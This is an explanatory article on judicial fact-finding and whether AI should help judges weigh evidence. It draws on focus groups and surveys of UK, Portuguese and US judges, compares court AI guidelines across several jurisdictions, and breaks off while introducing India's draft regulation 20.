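# Can AI help judges weigh evidence? Fact-finding, judicial discretion and the case for keeping it human

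## How a court finds facts, and in what sense this is discretion

In fact-finding, a judge decides from the evidence what happened. This comes before any ruling on how the law applies to those events, and in many disputes it determines who wins. Aharon Barak, in *El rol de la Corte Suprema en una democracia*, written when he was president of Israel's Supreme Court, divided judging into establishing the facts, establishing which law governs them, and applying that law. Courts of first instance do most of the fact-finding, since they hear a case from the beginning and see the witnesses.

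Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now read a case file and write a plausible account of what it proves. Many trial judges, including participants in UK focus groups, believe that fact-finding is the centre of their discretion and must stay human. Some would accept AI help once the facts are settled. Discretion here means room to decide by judgement where rules do not dictate the answer. Whether fact-finding fits that description depends on what judges do when they find facts.

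### The stages of a judgment

A small invented case shows the stages. A buyer in England pays a private seller £8,000 for a used car. Some months later a mechanic tells the buyer that the car was once in a crash. The buyer sues, saying that the seller promised, standing on the driveway, that the car had never crashed. The seller denies saying any such thing. Besides their two accounts there are:

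- a text message from the seller, sent the evening before the viewing, which reads "Clean car, no dramas, drives like new"
- a garage invoice, two years old and made out to the seller, for a new front bumper and for straightening part of the frame behind it, which the buyer found in the glovebox after the sale
- one witness, a friend of the buyer who came to the viewing and remembers hearing the promise.

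The judge first hears the buyer, the seller and the friend each answer questions from both sides, and reads the two documents. The judge also observes the witnesses' demeanour, meaning how they look and sound while giving evidence.

Next the judge decides whom to believe, which involves two separate questions. The first is credibility, which is whether a witness is telling the truth as they believe it. The friend may want to help the buyer, and that bears on credibility. An honest witness can still be wrong, so the judge must also assess reliability, which is whether the testimony is accurate. Here the judge would consider that the friend stood several metres away with the engine running, that the conversation took place ten months ago, and that the buyer has since retold the story in the friend's hearing.

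The judge then uses the testimony and documents to find the primary facts, which are things somebody could have seen or heard, such as whether the seller spoke the words or whether the car hit something two years before the sale. The judge has to infer other facts, which nobody observed. The seller's name on the invoice suggests that he knew about the damage, and the price suggests that the buyer thought the car was undamaged.

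Here the judge has to weigh the evidence, which means deciding how much each piece counts and what it all proves together. The invoice is strong evidence of a collision but not direct evidence of a promise. It shows that the seller had something to hide, but a person set on hiding a crash would be unlikely to leave the bill in the glovebox. The text message fits both stories, since "clean" might mean undamaged or just tidy. English law has no rule for resolving any of this.

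The judge then applies the law. If the seller made a false statement of fact that led the buyer to buy, English law gives the buyer a claim for misrepresentation. The last stage is the remedy, such as an order undoing the sale or an award of money. In a criminal case, the last stage is the sentence.

The stages overlap. The law determines which facts matter, so the judge in the car case does not need to decide what colour the car was. The judge may also go back to the evidence after noticing that a legal test depends on what the seller knew. In a jury trial, the jurors find the facts and the judge directs them on the law. In most civil trials in England, and in much of continental Europe, judges do both.

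### How sure the court must be

The standard of proof is how sure the court must be before it treats a fact as proved. The burden of proof determines which party loses if the court is not that sure. In the car case, the burden is on the buyer, who relies on the promise.

English civil courts apply the balance of probabilities, under which a fact is proved if it is more likely than not. American courts call much the same test the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts in both countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges now usually tell juries that this means being sure.

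German civil courts require stronger proof than English ones, at least on paper. According to the German chapter of the European Judicial Network's *Taking of evidence*, an official guide to civil procedure, even a high degree of probability does not prove a fact. The judge needs a degree of certainty that is enough for practical life and that silences remaining doubts without ruling them out entirely. Showing that a fact is more likely than not is enough only in special situations such as interim relief, where a court makes a temporary order before the full trial. The law firm Cross Channel Lawyers, in *Is the Standard of Proof any different under German Law*, states the ordinary test more starkly, saying that the judge must be personally and fully convinced.

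Suppose the judge, after hearing everyone, thinks it about 65 per cent likely that the seller made the promise. That is enough to prove the promise in England, but not in Germany, where the buyer would lose. If an English prosecutor charged the seller with fraud on this evidence alone, the jury should acquit. So a finding that the seller made the promise means that the evidence met the threshold that the legal system has chosen.

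It is less clear how far these formulas change results. None of these courts uses an official percentage, and a German judge who declares herself convinced may be no surer than an English judge who finds something more likely than not. For criminal trials, *Basic Concepts of German Criminal Procedure* (2011) similarly questions whether the continental standard of personal conviction is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, as common-law lawyers sometimes suppose.

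### Free evaluation of evidence

Free evaluation of evidence is the principle that no fixed rule sets the weight a judge must give a piece of evidence. It began as a reform. Courts in much of continental Europe once used a system of legal proofs, in which the law set the value of evidence. Two eyewitnesses who agreed counted as full proof, and one counted as half. The buyer's single friend could never have been enough under that rule, however honest and well placed.

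France abandoned the system during the Revolution. According to a commentary by the Conseil constitutionnel, the country's constitutional court, two deputies, Duport and Thouret, won approval on 26 December 1790 for a plan to rest jury verdicts on *intime conviction*, or inner conviction, formed by listening to the oral debate. A law of September 1791 adopted the principle, and it survives in the present code. French Business Law's *Article 353* reproduces the instruction that the presiding judge reads aloud in the *cour d'assises*, the court for the gravest crimes. Judges and jurors are to ask themselves, in silence, what impression the evidence has made on their reason, and then whether they have an *intime conviction*. The instruction now also mentions a duty to give reasons. For other offences, French Business Law's *Article 427 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure* gives a similar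 rule. Any method of proof is allowed and the judge decides by personal conviction, but only on evidence that the parties have had the chance to debate in court.

In German law, section 261 of the Code of Criminal Procedure (StPO) tells the court to decide by its free conviction, drawn from the trial. Section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure (ZPO) does the same for civil cases. In the English version that Cross Channel Lawyers quote, the civil court decides "at its discretion and conviction" whether an allegation is true, but the translator added the word "discretion". The German phrase is *freie Überzeugung*, free conviction. Section 286 also requires the court to set out in its judgment the reasons that led to the conviction.

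Freedom of evaluation has limits, which differ between countries. In the car case, the buyer and the seller would both testify as ordinary witnesses in England. In Germany, as the European Judicial Network explains, only someone who is not a party can be a witness, and the court formally questions the parties only as a fallback. The judge may still take account of what they say, because the decision rests on the entire content of the proceedings. A few German rules fix the value of certain evidence, such as public documents and the court's own record.

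French civil law goes further. According to the French chapter of the European Judicial Network's *Taking of evidence*, judges assess witnesses freely, but the parties' own declarations have no evidential value. The law also requires written proof of legal transactions worth more than €1,500, with exceptions, including one for dealings between traders. If the court treated the seller's words as a term of the contract, the buyer would in principle need written proof and would have to rely mainly on the text message. If it treated them as a deception, the buyer could prove it by any means, including the friend's testimony.

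Common-law judges practise free evaluation, though they do not usually call it that. Their rules of evidence mostly govern what the court may hear and give little guidance on how much weight to give evidence. English statutes that address weight tend to list considerations and leave the judge to decide how much each one matters. For example, under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, a judge who relies on a written statement whose author does not come to court, such as the garage's invoice, should consider points like whether the author wrote it at the time of the events and whether anyone had a motive to misrepresent them.

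### Why higher courts leave the findings alone

A losing party can usually appeal, but appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. This deference strongly influences how judges think about fact-finding.

The leading American authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson was the only woman to apply to be recreation director of a small North Carolina city, and a committee of five gave the job to a man, Mr Kincaid. The trial judge heard Anderson, Kincaid and all five committee members over two days and found that the city had refused her the job because of her sex. One disputed point was whether the committee had seriously asked anyone but Anderson how a spouse would feel about evening work. The judge thought it had not, but the court of appeals read the same testimony the other way and reversed.

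In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, the US Supreme Court restored the original finding. Under Rule 52(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an appeal court may set aside findings of fact only if they are "clearly erroneous". If the trial judge's account is plausible in light of the whole record, it stands, even if the appeal judges would have weighed the evidence differently. Later courts most often quote the Court's sentence that, where two views of the evidence are permissible, "the factfinder's choice between them cannot be clearly erroneous", as the Ninth Circuit did in *Martino v. Popoff* (2021). The appeal court's diligence makes no difference. The Supreme Court reversed the court of appeals in *Anderson* even though, as Justice Powell pointed out while agreeing with the result, that court had gone through the entire record meticulously.

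One reason for the rule is that the trial judge saw the witnesses' demeanour and the appeal judges did not. But the US Supreme Court also applied the rule to findings based on documents and inferences, where the appeal judges can see just as much. It relied on the trial judge's experience in finding facts and on the effort of doing the work twice. It also noted that a document can contradict a witness so plainly that believing the witness is clear error. In the car case, then, the appeal judges would defer to the trial judge's reading of the invoice as well as her impression of the friend.

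The English authority is *Fage v Chobani* (2014), in which a Greek producer objected to an American-made product being sold in Britain as "Greek yoghurt". After seven days of evidence, the trial judge found that a substantial part of the public took the phrase to mean yoghurt made in Greece. Chobani challenged this and other findings, but the Court of Appeal declined to reopen them. Lord Justice Lewison reasoned that the trial is the "first and last night of the show", and that a rerun would use up scarce resources and seldom change the result. He also said that the trial judge takes in "the whole of the sea of evidence" while an appeal court goes "island hopping", and that a transcript cannot recreate the atmosphere of a courtroom. He applied the same rule to the evaluation of facts and to inferences, and added that a judge's reasons need not deal with every argument. *Trade Marks* (2024),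 a case note on a 2024 supermarket dispute, records that the UK Supreme Court has since approved the passage.

Not every country gives trial judges this protection, which is strongest in the common-law world. In France, a court of appeal examines the facts afresh, and only the court above it, the Cour de cassation, largely cannot review the assessment of evidence.

### Discretion in which sense?

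An obvious objection to calling any of this discretion is that a judge is no more free to choose the facts than a doctor is to choose a diagnosis. The seller either said that the car had never crashed or he did not. If a judge believed he had not said it but found that he had because the buyer needed the money more, she would be breaking her duty.

Jerome Frank, an American appeal judge, gave the classic opposing answer in *Say It with Music* (1948). The events took place in the past and out of the judge's presence, so she has to work as a historian. Frank argued that it is misleading to say she "finds" the facts, because they are not ready-made for her to discover. She forms an opinion from the stories of fallible witnesses. Frank is right that the judge has only indirect access to the facts, but her opinion about whether the seller made the promise can still be mistaken.

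In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished three senses of "discretion", two of which he called weak. In one weak sense, an official has discretion if the standard cannot be applied mechanically and calls for judgement. His example is a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol when it is hard to tell who they are. In the other weak sense, an official has discretion if nobody can review and reverse the decision, as with an umpire whose ruling is final. An official has discretion in the strong sense only if no standard set by the relevant authority binds him on the point. A sergeant told to pick any five men has this kind of discretion. He can still choose foolishly or unfairly, but he cannot disobey the order by choosing the wrong men.

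Fact-finding is not discretion in the strong sense, because the judge must follow a standard, which is to find what happened if the evidence proves it to the required degree. But the rules already described make it discretion in both weak senses. Under free evaluation, she cannot apply the standard mechanically, because no rule sets how much an invoice in a glovebox counts. Under appellate deference, her decision is very often final, because hardly anyone is in a position to rule that she gave the invoice the wrong weight. This explains why judges describe fact-finding as the core of their discretion, although they are looking for a truth they did not choose. On a point of law, by contrast, the judge has statutes and precedents to follow, and the appeal court will correct a mistake.

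Some findings are closer to discretion in the strong sense. Whether a slow collision with a gatepost counts as a "crash" depends partly on how the judge understands the word, so two careful judges might differ without either being wrong about what happened. The choice of remedy is closer still. When the seller's false statement was not fraudulent, English law lets the court keep the sale in place and award money instead, if it thinks that fair.

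Which sense of discretion a judge has in mind matters for the debate about AI. If fact-finding were discretion in the strong sense, there would be no correct answer against which to test software or a judge. In fact both can be right or wrong, though the truth is seldom available for comparison outside experiments. Discretion in the sense of finality is a reason for caution, because a mistake in the findings will probably survive an appeal, whether it came from the judge or from software she relied on.

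### Five levels of help

"AI help with the evidence" can mean very different things, listed below from the least to the most intrusive. The first four levels are decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person decides.

1. **Finding documents.** The parties hand over two years of messages and a box of car papers. The software searches them and returns the text message and the invoice.
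2. **Summarising them.** The software condenses the invoice, the messages and the three witness statements into a page, perhaps with a timeline that runs from the repair to the sale.
3. **Checking them against a list.** The judge has a list of points to cover, such as whether the friend's account matches the buyer's on the date and the words, and whether her draft deals with the place where the buyer found the invoice. The software marks any point that the draft has missed. It does not suggest how much the point should count.
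4. **Weighing them.** The software reports that the friend's testimony deserves little weight because of the noise and the delay, that the text message slightly favours the buyer, and that the seller probably made the promise. The judge reads this and reaches her own decision.
5. **Deciding.** The software finds that the seller made the promise and orders him to pay, and no judge reconsiders the evidence before the order takes effect.

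Judges who want to keep fact-finding human usually mean to draw the line before the fourth level. But tools used below that level can also affect how much weight evidence gets. A summary that describes the invoice as "bumper repair" and leaves out the straightened frame makes the collision seem minor, even though nobody asked the software to weigh anything. If a search misses the text message, the message gets no weight. A checklist with six questions about the friend's memory and none about the seller's motive draws the judge's attention to the friend. A tool therefore stays below the fourth level only if the judge goes back to the invoice, the message and the testimony and decides for herself how much each one counts.

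## What judges say about AI and evidence

For *Interacting with AI at Work* (2025), Solovey, Flanagan and Chen asked 12 serving UK judges which parts of their work AI could help with and which should stay with a person. Some of the judges said fact-finding should stay with a person.

Five of the judges sat in the UK Supreme Court, one in the Court of Appeal, five in the High Court and one in the County Court, which hears most ordinary civil claims. They met in three groups of two to six people, one online and two in London, for 60 minutes each. Two researchers led each discussion from a prepared list of questions about how judges work now, what they thought of AI, and how it might change particular tasks. One researcher then read the transcripts and sorted the remarks into themes, starting from the study's aims and adding themes the judges raised. To protect confidentiality, the researchers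 did not say who made which remark.

Only the High Court and County Court judges regularly try cases, so at most half of the participants were talking about fact-finding that they currently do themselves.

### Trials and appeals

One participant said that whether AI could help set out the facts depends heavily on the level of court. Finding the facts is one of a first-instance judge's most important tasks, the participant said, and the judge could not rely on AI to set them out because "it may depend on who's telling the truth". On appeal, where it is "extremely tedious to set out the facts", the participant would welcome AI help. A judge who mostly handles first-instance cases agreed, describing fact-finding as the main part of the job in the county court and "very much on the human side of the boundary".

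The car case from the previous section shows why a description of the facts drafted by software can be acceptable in an appeal court but not in a trial court. An appeal judge usually begins her judgment by describing the sale, the invoice and the conversation on the driveway. She takes these facts from the trial judge's findings, which she will seldom reopen, so she can check a software draft line by line against the trial judgment. The trial judge has no such text to check against, and when she writes that the seller promised the car had never crashed, she is deciding that the promise was made.

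The first participant's reason concerns credibility, which is only part of fact-finding. It fits the driveway conversation, where two people give opposite accounts, but it fits the garage invoice less well. Nobody disputes the invoice's contents, and the judge has to work out what they prove.

The researchers' prepared questions did not mention evidence or witnesses. They asked, for example, which tasks should always involve a person even if AI could do them as well or better. The researchers also drew up a list of judges' tasks with the first group's help and showed it to the later groups. The list had no separate entry for hearing witnesses or finding facts. The judges raised the subject anyway, which suggests that it matters to them. But because it was not a prepared question, the researchers did not ask each of the 12 judges whether they agreed, and the published quotations on the point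 come from only two speakers.

### Other reasons for wanting a person

Several participants gave reasons that apply to judging as a whole, including the weighing of evidence.

A participant said that judges are personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name and therefore have to check all of it. This permits a good deal of AI help, provided the judge can check the result. Checking a date in a timeline takes a minute. But to check a statement that the testimony of the buyer's friend deserves little weight, the judge would have to go back to that testimony and weigh it herself, so the AI would save her little time.

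Participants also said that the people in a case take comfort in having a human being listen to them and decide on the evidence. One said that the catharsis of a trial helps disputes end peacefully, because the loser can feel that the hearing was fair, understand the result and move on without agreeing with it.

The stakes also mattered to participants. One could imagine a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool resolving a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, but struggled to see any role for AI in deciding whether to send someone to prison or take their children into care. A participant thought society might conclude that, as a matter of principle, a human must decide whether to remove children, even if AI would do it better. Someone in the same discussion cautioned that attitudes could change after, say, 15 years of AI making decisions in other parts of life.

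*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later book chapter based on the same transcripts, reports two comments that the researchers had left out of the first paper. In one, a judge said that a critical part of writing a judgment is thinking the result through "in a human way", whereas AI works by prediction and does not reason like that. The other was about recruitment. New High Court judges usually take a large pay cut, and the speaker feared that lawyers would stop applying if AI made the work less enjoyable. Neither comment was specifically about evidence, but the first would apply to findings of fact, since judges have to give reasons for them. The omission of both comments from the first paper also shows how much the published account depends on what the researchers chose to include, and only one of them had coded the transcripts.

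### Where the judges would accept help

The participants drew their boundaries in different places, and some of those boundaries conflict. A £500 dispute over a used car can depend on a promise made on a driveway, just as an £8,000 dispute can, and software that resolved the smaller case would have to decide whether to believe the buyer or the seller. A judge must hear both cases if fact-finding is reserved for humans, but software may find the facts in the smaller one if the boundary is the amount at stake. The quotations are anonymous, so they don't show whether any one judge held both views.

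Part of the conflict disappears when nobody contests the facts. If a customer never answers a claim for an unpaid bill, for example, there is little evidence to weigh. One participant said that people bring about 1.5 million small money claims each year and that the vast majority never reach a judge. This participant could imagine AI resolving many of them, and said that most are very simple, though plenty are not.

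Some participants wanted more than clerical help. One was certain that AI could save 10 per cent of their time by reading the paperwork and giving a short summary and a "suggestion of what the right answer is". That is the fourth of the five levels in the previous section, where software weighs the material and the judge reaches her own decision. Another complained that English judgments are too long because three-quarters of each one sets out the facts, the law and the arguments, and wanted AI to write that part and leave the judge to add the decision. This would save an appeal judge some copying, but a trial judge would also be handing over the findings of fact, unless she had already made them.

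More of the judges supported using AI to search documents. All agreed that there are sometimes too many documents to read. One thought that AI could at least pick out the relevant material in cases too large for any person to absorb. Another suggested that it could reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a view one already holds, since the software has no information about what answer the judge expects. That advantage would depend on how the judge words the search, because a request for "messages showing that the seller knew about the crash" reveals the expected answer.

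Participants also thought that AI could recommend sentences after analysing the background and earlier cases, and suggest fair settlement sums for personal injury claims. Both tasks usually come after someone has established or assumed the facts, which fits the view that AI is safer to use in later steps.

The judges doubted summaries partly because they had seen poor results. One participant had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise documents, found it "very bad at that", and would not have trusted it with material they did not already know. Others had seen chatbots invent citations or report the opposite of what a case decided. These experiences date from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems may well do better. The judges also feared that they would stop opening the documents themselves. One explained that a reader browsing through case papers comes across things that do not fit and that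 they would not necessarily have found otherwise. In the car case, this might be the line on the invoice about the straightened frame. Better software would not remove this worry and could make it worse, because judges have less reason to open the originals when the summaries are usually right.

### Whether other judges agree

Focus groups can show the range of people's views and the reasons behind them, but not how common each view is. These 12 judges had agreed to spend an hour discussing AI, and five of them came from a court with only 12 seats, so they are not a cross-section of the judiciary. Two larger surveys give some idea of opinion elsewhere, though neither was designed to answer this question.

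*Surveying Judges about artificial intelligence* (Martinho, 2024) analysed 279 questionnaires that judges at all levels in Portugal completed in March and April 2023. Solovey and colleagues sum up the results as wariness of robot judges and enthusiasm for AI clerks, though the enthusiasm was moderate. For each of four stages of a judge's work, the judges chose how much automation, from none to full, would lead to the fairest outcome. For the first stage, gathering information, 21 per cent preferred high or full automation. Only about 3 per cent did for each of the other stages: analysing the information, choosing a decision and writing it up.

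These figures show little about how judges view the use of AI to weigh evidence, because the survey defined the first stage as collecting legislation, legal scholarship and earlier judgments. Judges who welcomed automation at that stage were supporting automated legal research. Weighing testimony would presumably belong to the second stage, but so would analysing legal arguments, and the answers do not distinguish between the two.

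The survey covered evidence in one place, where judges were each invited to comment on how AI might affect one legal principle, chosen at random by the software. One of the principles was the free assessment of evidence, the Portuguese version of the principle described in the previous section. Portuguese civil procedure tells the judge to assess evidence "according to his prudent conviction about each fact", with exceptions such as facts that only a document can prove. Martinho classed ten of the 21 comments on this principle as negative, two as positive and nine as neutral or mixed. It was the only one of six principles to receive more negative comments than positive ones. Equality before the law, for instance, received seven positive comments and four negative.

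The judges' subject was chosen at random, so the negative comments about evidence cannot simply have come from people looking for a chance to complain. This makes the comparison more useful than the small numbers suggest. One judge called assessing evidence "the core of the art of being a Judge" and saw greater difficulty and danger in using AI there. Another wrote that AI is "totally incompatible with the evaluation of evidence".

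A third comment is harder to interpret. In the published English version, a judge says that free assessment matters most "at the sentencing stage" and that new technologies should not intervene "once the facts have been established". Read literally, this reverses the UK judges' position, because it would keep AI out after fact-finding. But the judges answered the questionnaire in Portuguese, and the Portuguese word *sentença* can mean any judgment. The judge may have meant the stage at which a court writes its judgment, including its findings.

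Martinho concludes that judges believe assessing evidence should be inherently human, but 21 comments are too few to establish this for the judiciary as a whole. Martinho describes the sample as representative because of its mix of gender, career stage, type of court and district. However, 54 per cent of Supreme Court judges took part, compared with only 12 per cent of judges in the lower courts, where most fact-finding happens. Martinho also took the roughly bell-shaped curve of respondents' attitudes to technology as a sign that the sample was not biased, but that curve is not evidence of what the other 88 per cent of lower-court judges think.

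For the second survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a short questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 United States federal judges in their survey population. They received 112 responses (22.3 per cent). Linna told Northwestern University (2026) that, as far as the team knew, no earlier study of federal judges' use of AI had used a random sample. Random selection prevents researchers from choosing judges who are already interested in AI, but the judges still decided whether to reply.

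More than 60 per cent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. The most common uses were legal research (30 per cent) and reviewing documents (15.5 per cent). Of the 110 judges who answered a question about tasks, five said they used AI to inform decisions and two said they used it to make decisions. Jaitley and colleagues did not ask what kind of decisions these were, so the decisions might have concerned the facts, the law or the court's timetable. They also did not ask about weighing evidence or judging credibility.

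A few judges commented in writing on using AI to work with facts, and they disagreed. One, who was very optimistic about AI, thought it could help develop chronologies and findings of fact. Another valued it for summarising trial transcripts and finding particular testimony. A third said a colleague's AI summary of the facts in a transcript had included a witness who never testified. A fourth insisted that nothing can replace reading what the parties submit and that AI should never be a shortcut for reviewing the record.

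The American judges gave different reasons from the British ones. Most of their objections concerned invented cases, careless users and the loss of research and writing skills. None of those who commented argued, as the UK participant did, that fact-finding depends on who is telling the truth. This may be because the questions were mainly about software and office policy. The sample included bankruptcy and appeal judges as well as trial judges. Among the district judges, who preside over most federal trials, 46.5 per cent had never used any of the listed AI tools at work, and slightly more were concerned about AI than were optimistic about it.

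Nobody knows how many judges want to keep fact-finding human, because no one has surveyed a large sample of trial judges on the question. Two UK judges said directly that they do, and several Portuguese judges wrote something close to it. It is reasonable to guess that many judges hold this view, since it came up in two legal systems without much prompting, but there is no evidence that most do. The positive comments in Portugal and the American judge who hoped for help with findings of fact show that judges are not unanimous.

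Even a full count of judges' views would not show that the majority was right. Trial judges know better than anyone what the work involves, but they seldom learn whether they believed the right witness. They also have a personal interest in the answer, as the participant who worried about recruitment acknowledged.

### Positions taken in public

Henrique Araújo, then president of Portugal's Supreme Court, opened a conference on AI in May 2023. In his speech, printed in the Supremo Tribunal de Justiça's *Tribunais e Inteligência Artificial* (2023), he said that the analysis of evidence lies outside automatic assessment and needs the evaluation, sensitivity and good sense of judges. He said the same of the legal reasoning in a judgment, so he did not share the view that AI becomes acceptable once the facts are settled. He saw a place for it in calculations, in searching for sources and precedents,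 and in detecting logical contradictions. Using it to look for contradictions in a judge's own draft findings would be the third level of help, where software checks the work without suggesting how much any piece of evidence should count.

At the same conference, Martinho presented further results from the Portuguese survey. The judges ranked civil cases as the most suitable for new technology and criminal cases as the least, which matches the UK participants' concern about stakes. Their suggestions for software included a program that would let a judge mark facts that might matter to the decision during a hearing, which would leave the choice of facts to the judge. They also suggested a program that would prepare a draft decision, which could include findings, depending on what the judge gave it to work from.

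Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, sees a broader role for AI. In a speech on 5 May 2026, recorded in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), he predicted that lawyers and judges will use AI in "every aspect" of what they do, and said the change is already under way. He expects it to deliver justice faster and at more proportionate cost.

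Vos's "every aspect" literally includes finding the facts, but the prediction was about where judges will use AI, and it would come true even if trial judges used it only to search the documents and prepare a timeline. The county court judge who would leave fact-finding to humans could accept that use. The two would disagree only if Vos also expected software to advise on which witness to believe.

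## What court rules forbid and allow

The official guidance for judges in England and Wales does not mention using software to help decide which witness to believe. Quebec's courts advise their judges against it, and a committee of India's Supreme Court has proposed an absolute ban on scoring witnesses' credibility. Courts differ even on credibility, the part of fact-finding that a UK judge singled out in the focus groups.

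### Five sets of rules

In Australia, Chief Justice Andrew Bell issued the *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges* on 21 November 2024 for all courts in that state. In neighbouring Victoria, the Supreme Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026), dated 14 May, is shorter and applies only to that court's judges and registrars.

On 31 August 2026, the heads of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts in Canada signed common guidelines on judges' use of generative AI. The Superior Court's French text is titled *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*.

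India's Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026, are a draft that the Supreme Court's AI committee published for comment in June. The draft accompanies the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026).

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has issued two documents on AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises individual judges. Its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, guides senior judges and officials who are introducing AI tools. Scottish Legal News reports in its article *England* that the position statement bars AI from deciding outcomes or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion.

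These texts treat four tasks as follows, with Quebec's wording in translation.

| Rules | Summarising evidence | Assessing evidence | Judging credibility | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges* | Not mentioned | Judges "should not" use generative AI for "assessment or analysis of evidence" before judgment | Not named, but part of assessing evidence | Not named; no generative AI in formulating reasons for judgment |
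| Supreme Court of Victoria | Allowed, along with chronologies | AI is "not a substitute" for hearing evidence or for fact-finding | Not named | Not named; no generative AI for "judicial decision-making" |
| Cour supérieure du Québec and three other courts | Possible if "strictly descriptive" | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not named; no generative AI to determine the outcome |
| Supreme Court of India (draft) | Allowed with approval | No finding of fact "solely" on AI output; advice allowed | No "Risk Scoring", including for credibility | Advice allowed if a human decides; no risk scores |
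| Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025 guidance) | Listed as potentially useful | AI "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence" | Not named | Not named |

None of these rules treats the steps after fact-finding as safer. Some of the UK judges would have let AI recommend a sentence, but only India's draft mentions sentencing, and it covers sentencing and adjudication in the same clause. New South Wales keeps generative AI out of both the evidence and the reasons for judgment. Quebec's courts advise against using it for substantive legal reasoning, and the English guidance does not recommend it for legal analysis. A judge who settled the facts alone and then asked a chatbot to apply the law would go against the advice in all three places.

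The texts also differ in how strictly they are worded. Victoria's judges "must not" use generative AI for decision-making, while those in New South Wales "should not" use it on the evidence. Quebec's courts call their guidelines recommendations, but tell judges in one passage that AI "must not" be used to assess credibility or interpret disputed facts.

### When a summary becomes an assessment

Court rules mostly allow summarising, the second of the five levels of help described earlier. But a summary can affect how much weight the evidence gets.

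Quebec's courts distinguish descriptive selection from normative selection. In descriptive selection, the software reports who said or wrote what, and in what order, so that the judge can verify it at the source. Normative selection means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do that.

The distinction is useful but hard to keep to. Suppose the buyer's friend in the car case testifies for an hour and the software condenses this to a page. If the summary omits the remark about the running engine, every sentence in it can still be accurate, but the software has in effect treated the noise as unimportant. The Quebec judge must check the summary against the source. She will find a false sentence quickly that way, but she will notice an omission only if she goes through the whole testimony again. The courts' rule on chronologies avoids much of this problem, because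 it lets the software arrange only facts the judge has already picked out.

For now, Quebec judges can make little use of the permission to summarise testimony. The guidelines exclude confidential or identifiable data and notes on a current case. They also advise against giving recordings or transcripts to a generative tool until the courts have evaluated a tool for that purpose. A summary of the friend's testimony would have to be based on one of these materials. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, almost all material connected with a judge's deliberations falls within the protected categories.

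Victoria and England deal with confidentiality by approving particular tools. Judges in Victoria may use only court-approved AI for case-related matters, and the English position statement sets a similar rule. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists the features an approved tool must have, including UK data storage and no web access. English judges must also read the underlying documents even when they have a summary. A judge who follows this rule can use a summary of the car papers to find their way around them, but still has to read them.

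The guidelines for New South Wales judges do not mention using AI to summarise evidence, and it is unclear whether condensing a witness statement counts as "analysis". A cautious judge would probably assume that it does, because the restriction on analysis covers work done in preparation for giving reasons.

Courts disagree about whether judges may use AI to check a draft judgment. New South Wales judges should not submit any part of a draft to generative AI, even for proofreading, and Quebec's courts also exclude drafts. Victoria allows proofreading. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England's judiciary, puts his finished judgments into the judiciary's secure chatbot to look for inconsistencies. Such a check could reveal that a judge had given two different dates for the car repair, but it would not determine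 how much the invoice counts, so it belongs at the third level of help. New South Wales therefore forbids a use that has little to do with weighing evidence and that the former president of Portugal's Supreme Court was willing to accept.

### Using AI advice without handing over the decision

The rules differ most on the fourth level, where software suggests how much weight the evidence deserves and the judge then decides. For example, the software might rate the friend's testimony as deserving little weight, and the judge would then go back to the testimony and reach her own view.

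In New South Wales, a judge breaches the guidelines as soon as she uses generative AI to assess the evidence, whatever she does afterwards. The same is true under Quebec's guidelines. In Victoria, the answer depends on what counts as "judicial decision-making", which the court did not define. Its examples of supportive use are organising and finding material, summaries, chronologies, legal research and proofreading. Advice on which witness to believe is quite different from these, so the ban probably covers it.

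The English wording is less restrictive. The judge in this example has engaged directly with the evidence, so it is hard to argue that the software replaced her assessment. The position statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and a judge could do that with advice about a witness. The guidance discourages using AI for legal analysis on the ground that "current public AI chatbots" do not do it convincingly, an objection that would weaken if the judiciary approved a better tool. Neither document clearly endorses asking AI for an opinion on the evidence, so English judges cannot assume it is allowed. But an English judge who asked for one would be at less risk of breaking the rules than a judge in Sydney.

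The Australian and Quebec bans cover only generative AI. Before Victoria's court wrote its rules, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* had recommended prohibiting the use of any kind of AI for judicial decision-making. The court defined AI broadly but expressly banned only generative AI. A program that scored a witness's vocal stress without writing any text might fall outside that ban, although judges in Victoria would still have to exercise their own judgment.

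In November 2025 Bell announced a review of New South Wales's Practice Note SC Gen 23, which governs how solicitors and barristers use generative AI, and invited submissions until 18 December, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Civil litigation practice and Gen AI* (2025). The judges' guidelines are a separate document with their own provision for regular review. Bell did not seem ready to relax the rules in September 2025, when he said that some of his concerns had increased, according to Neilson's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule* (2025).

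### India's regulation 20

India's draft covers findings of fact in more detail than the other texts. Regulation 20 lists prohibited uses and describes the prohibitions as absolute, so no authority could relax them. Three of its clauses concern judging.

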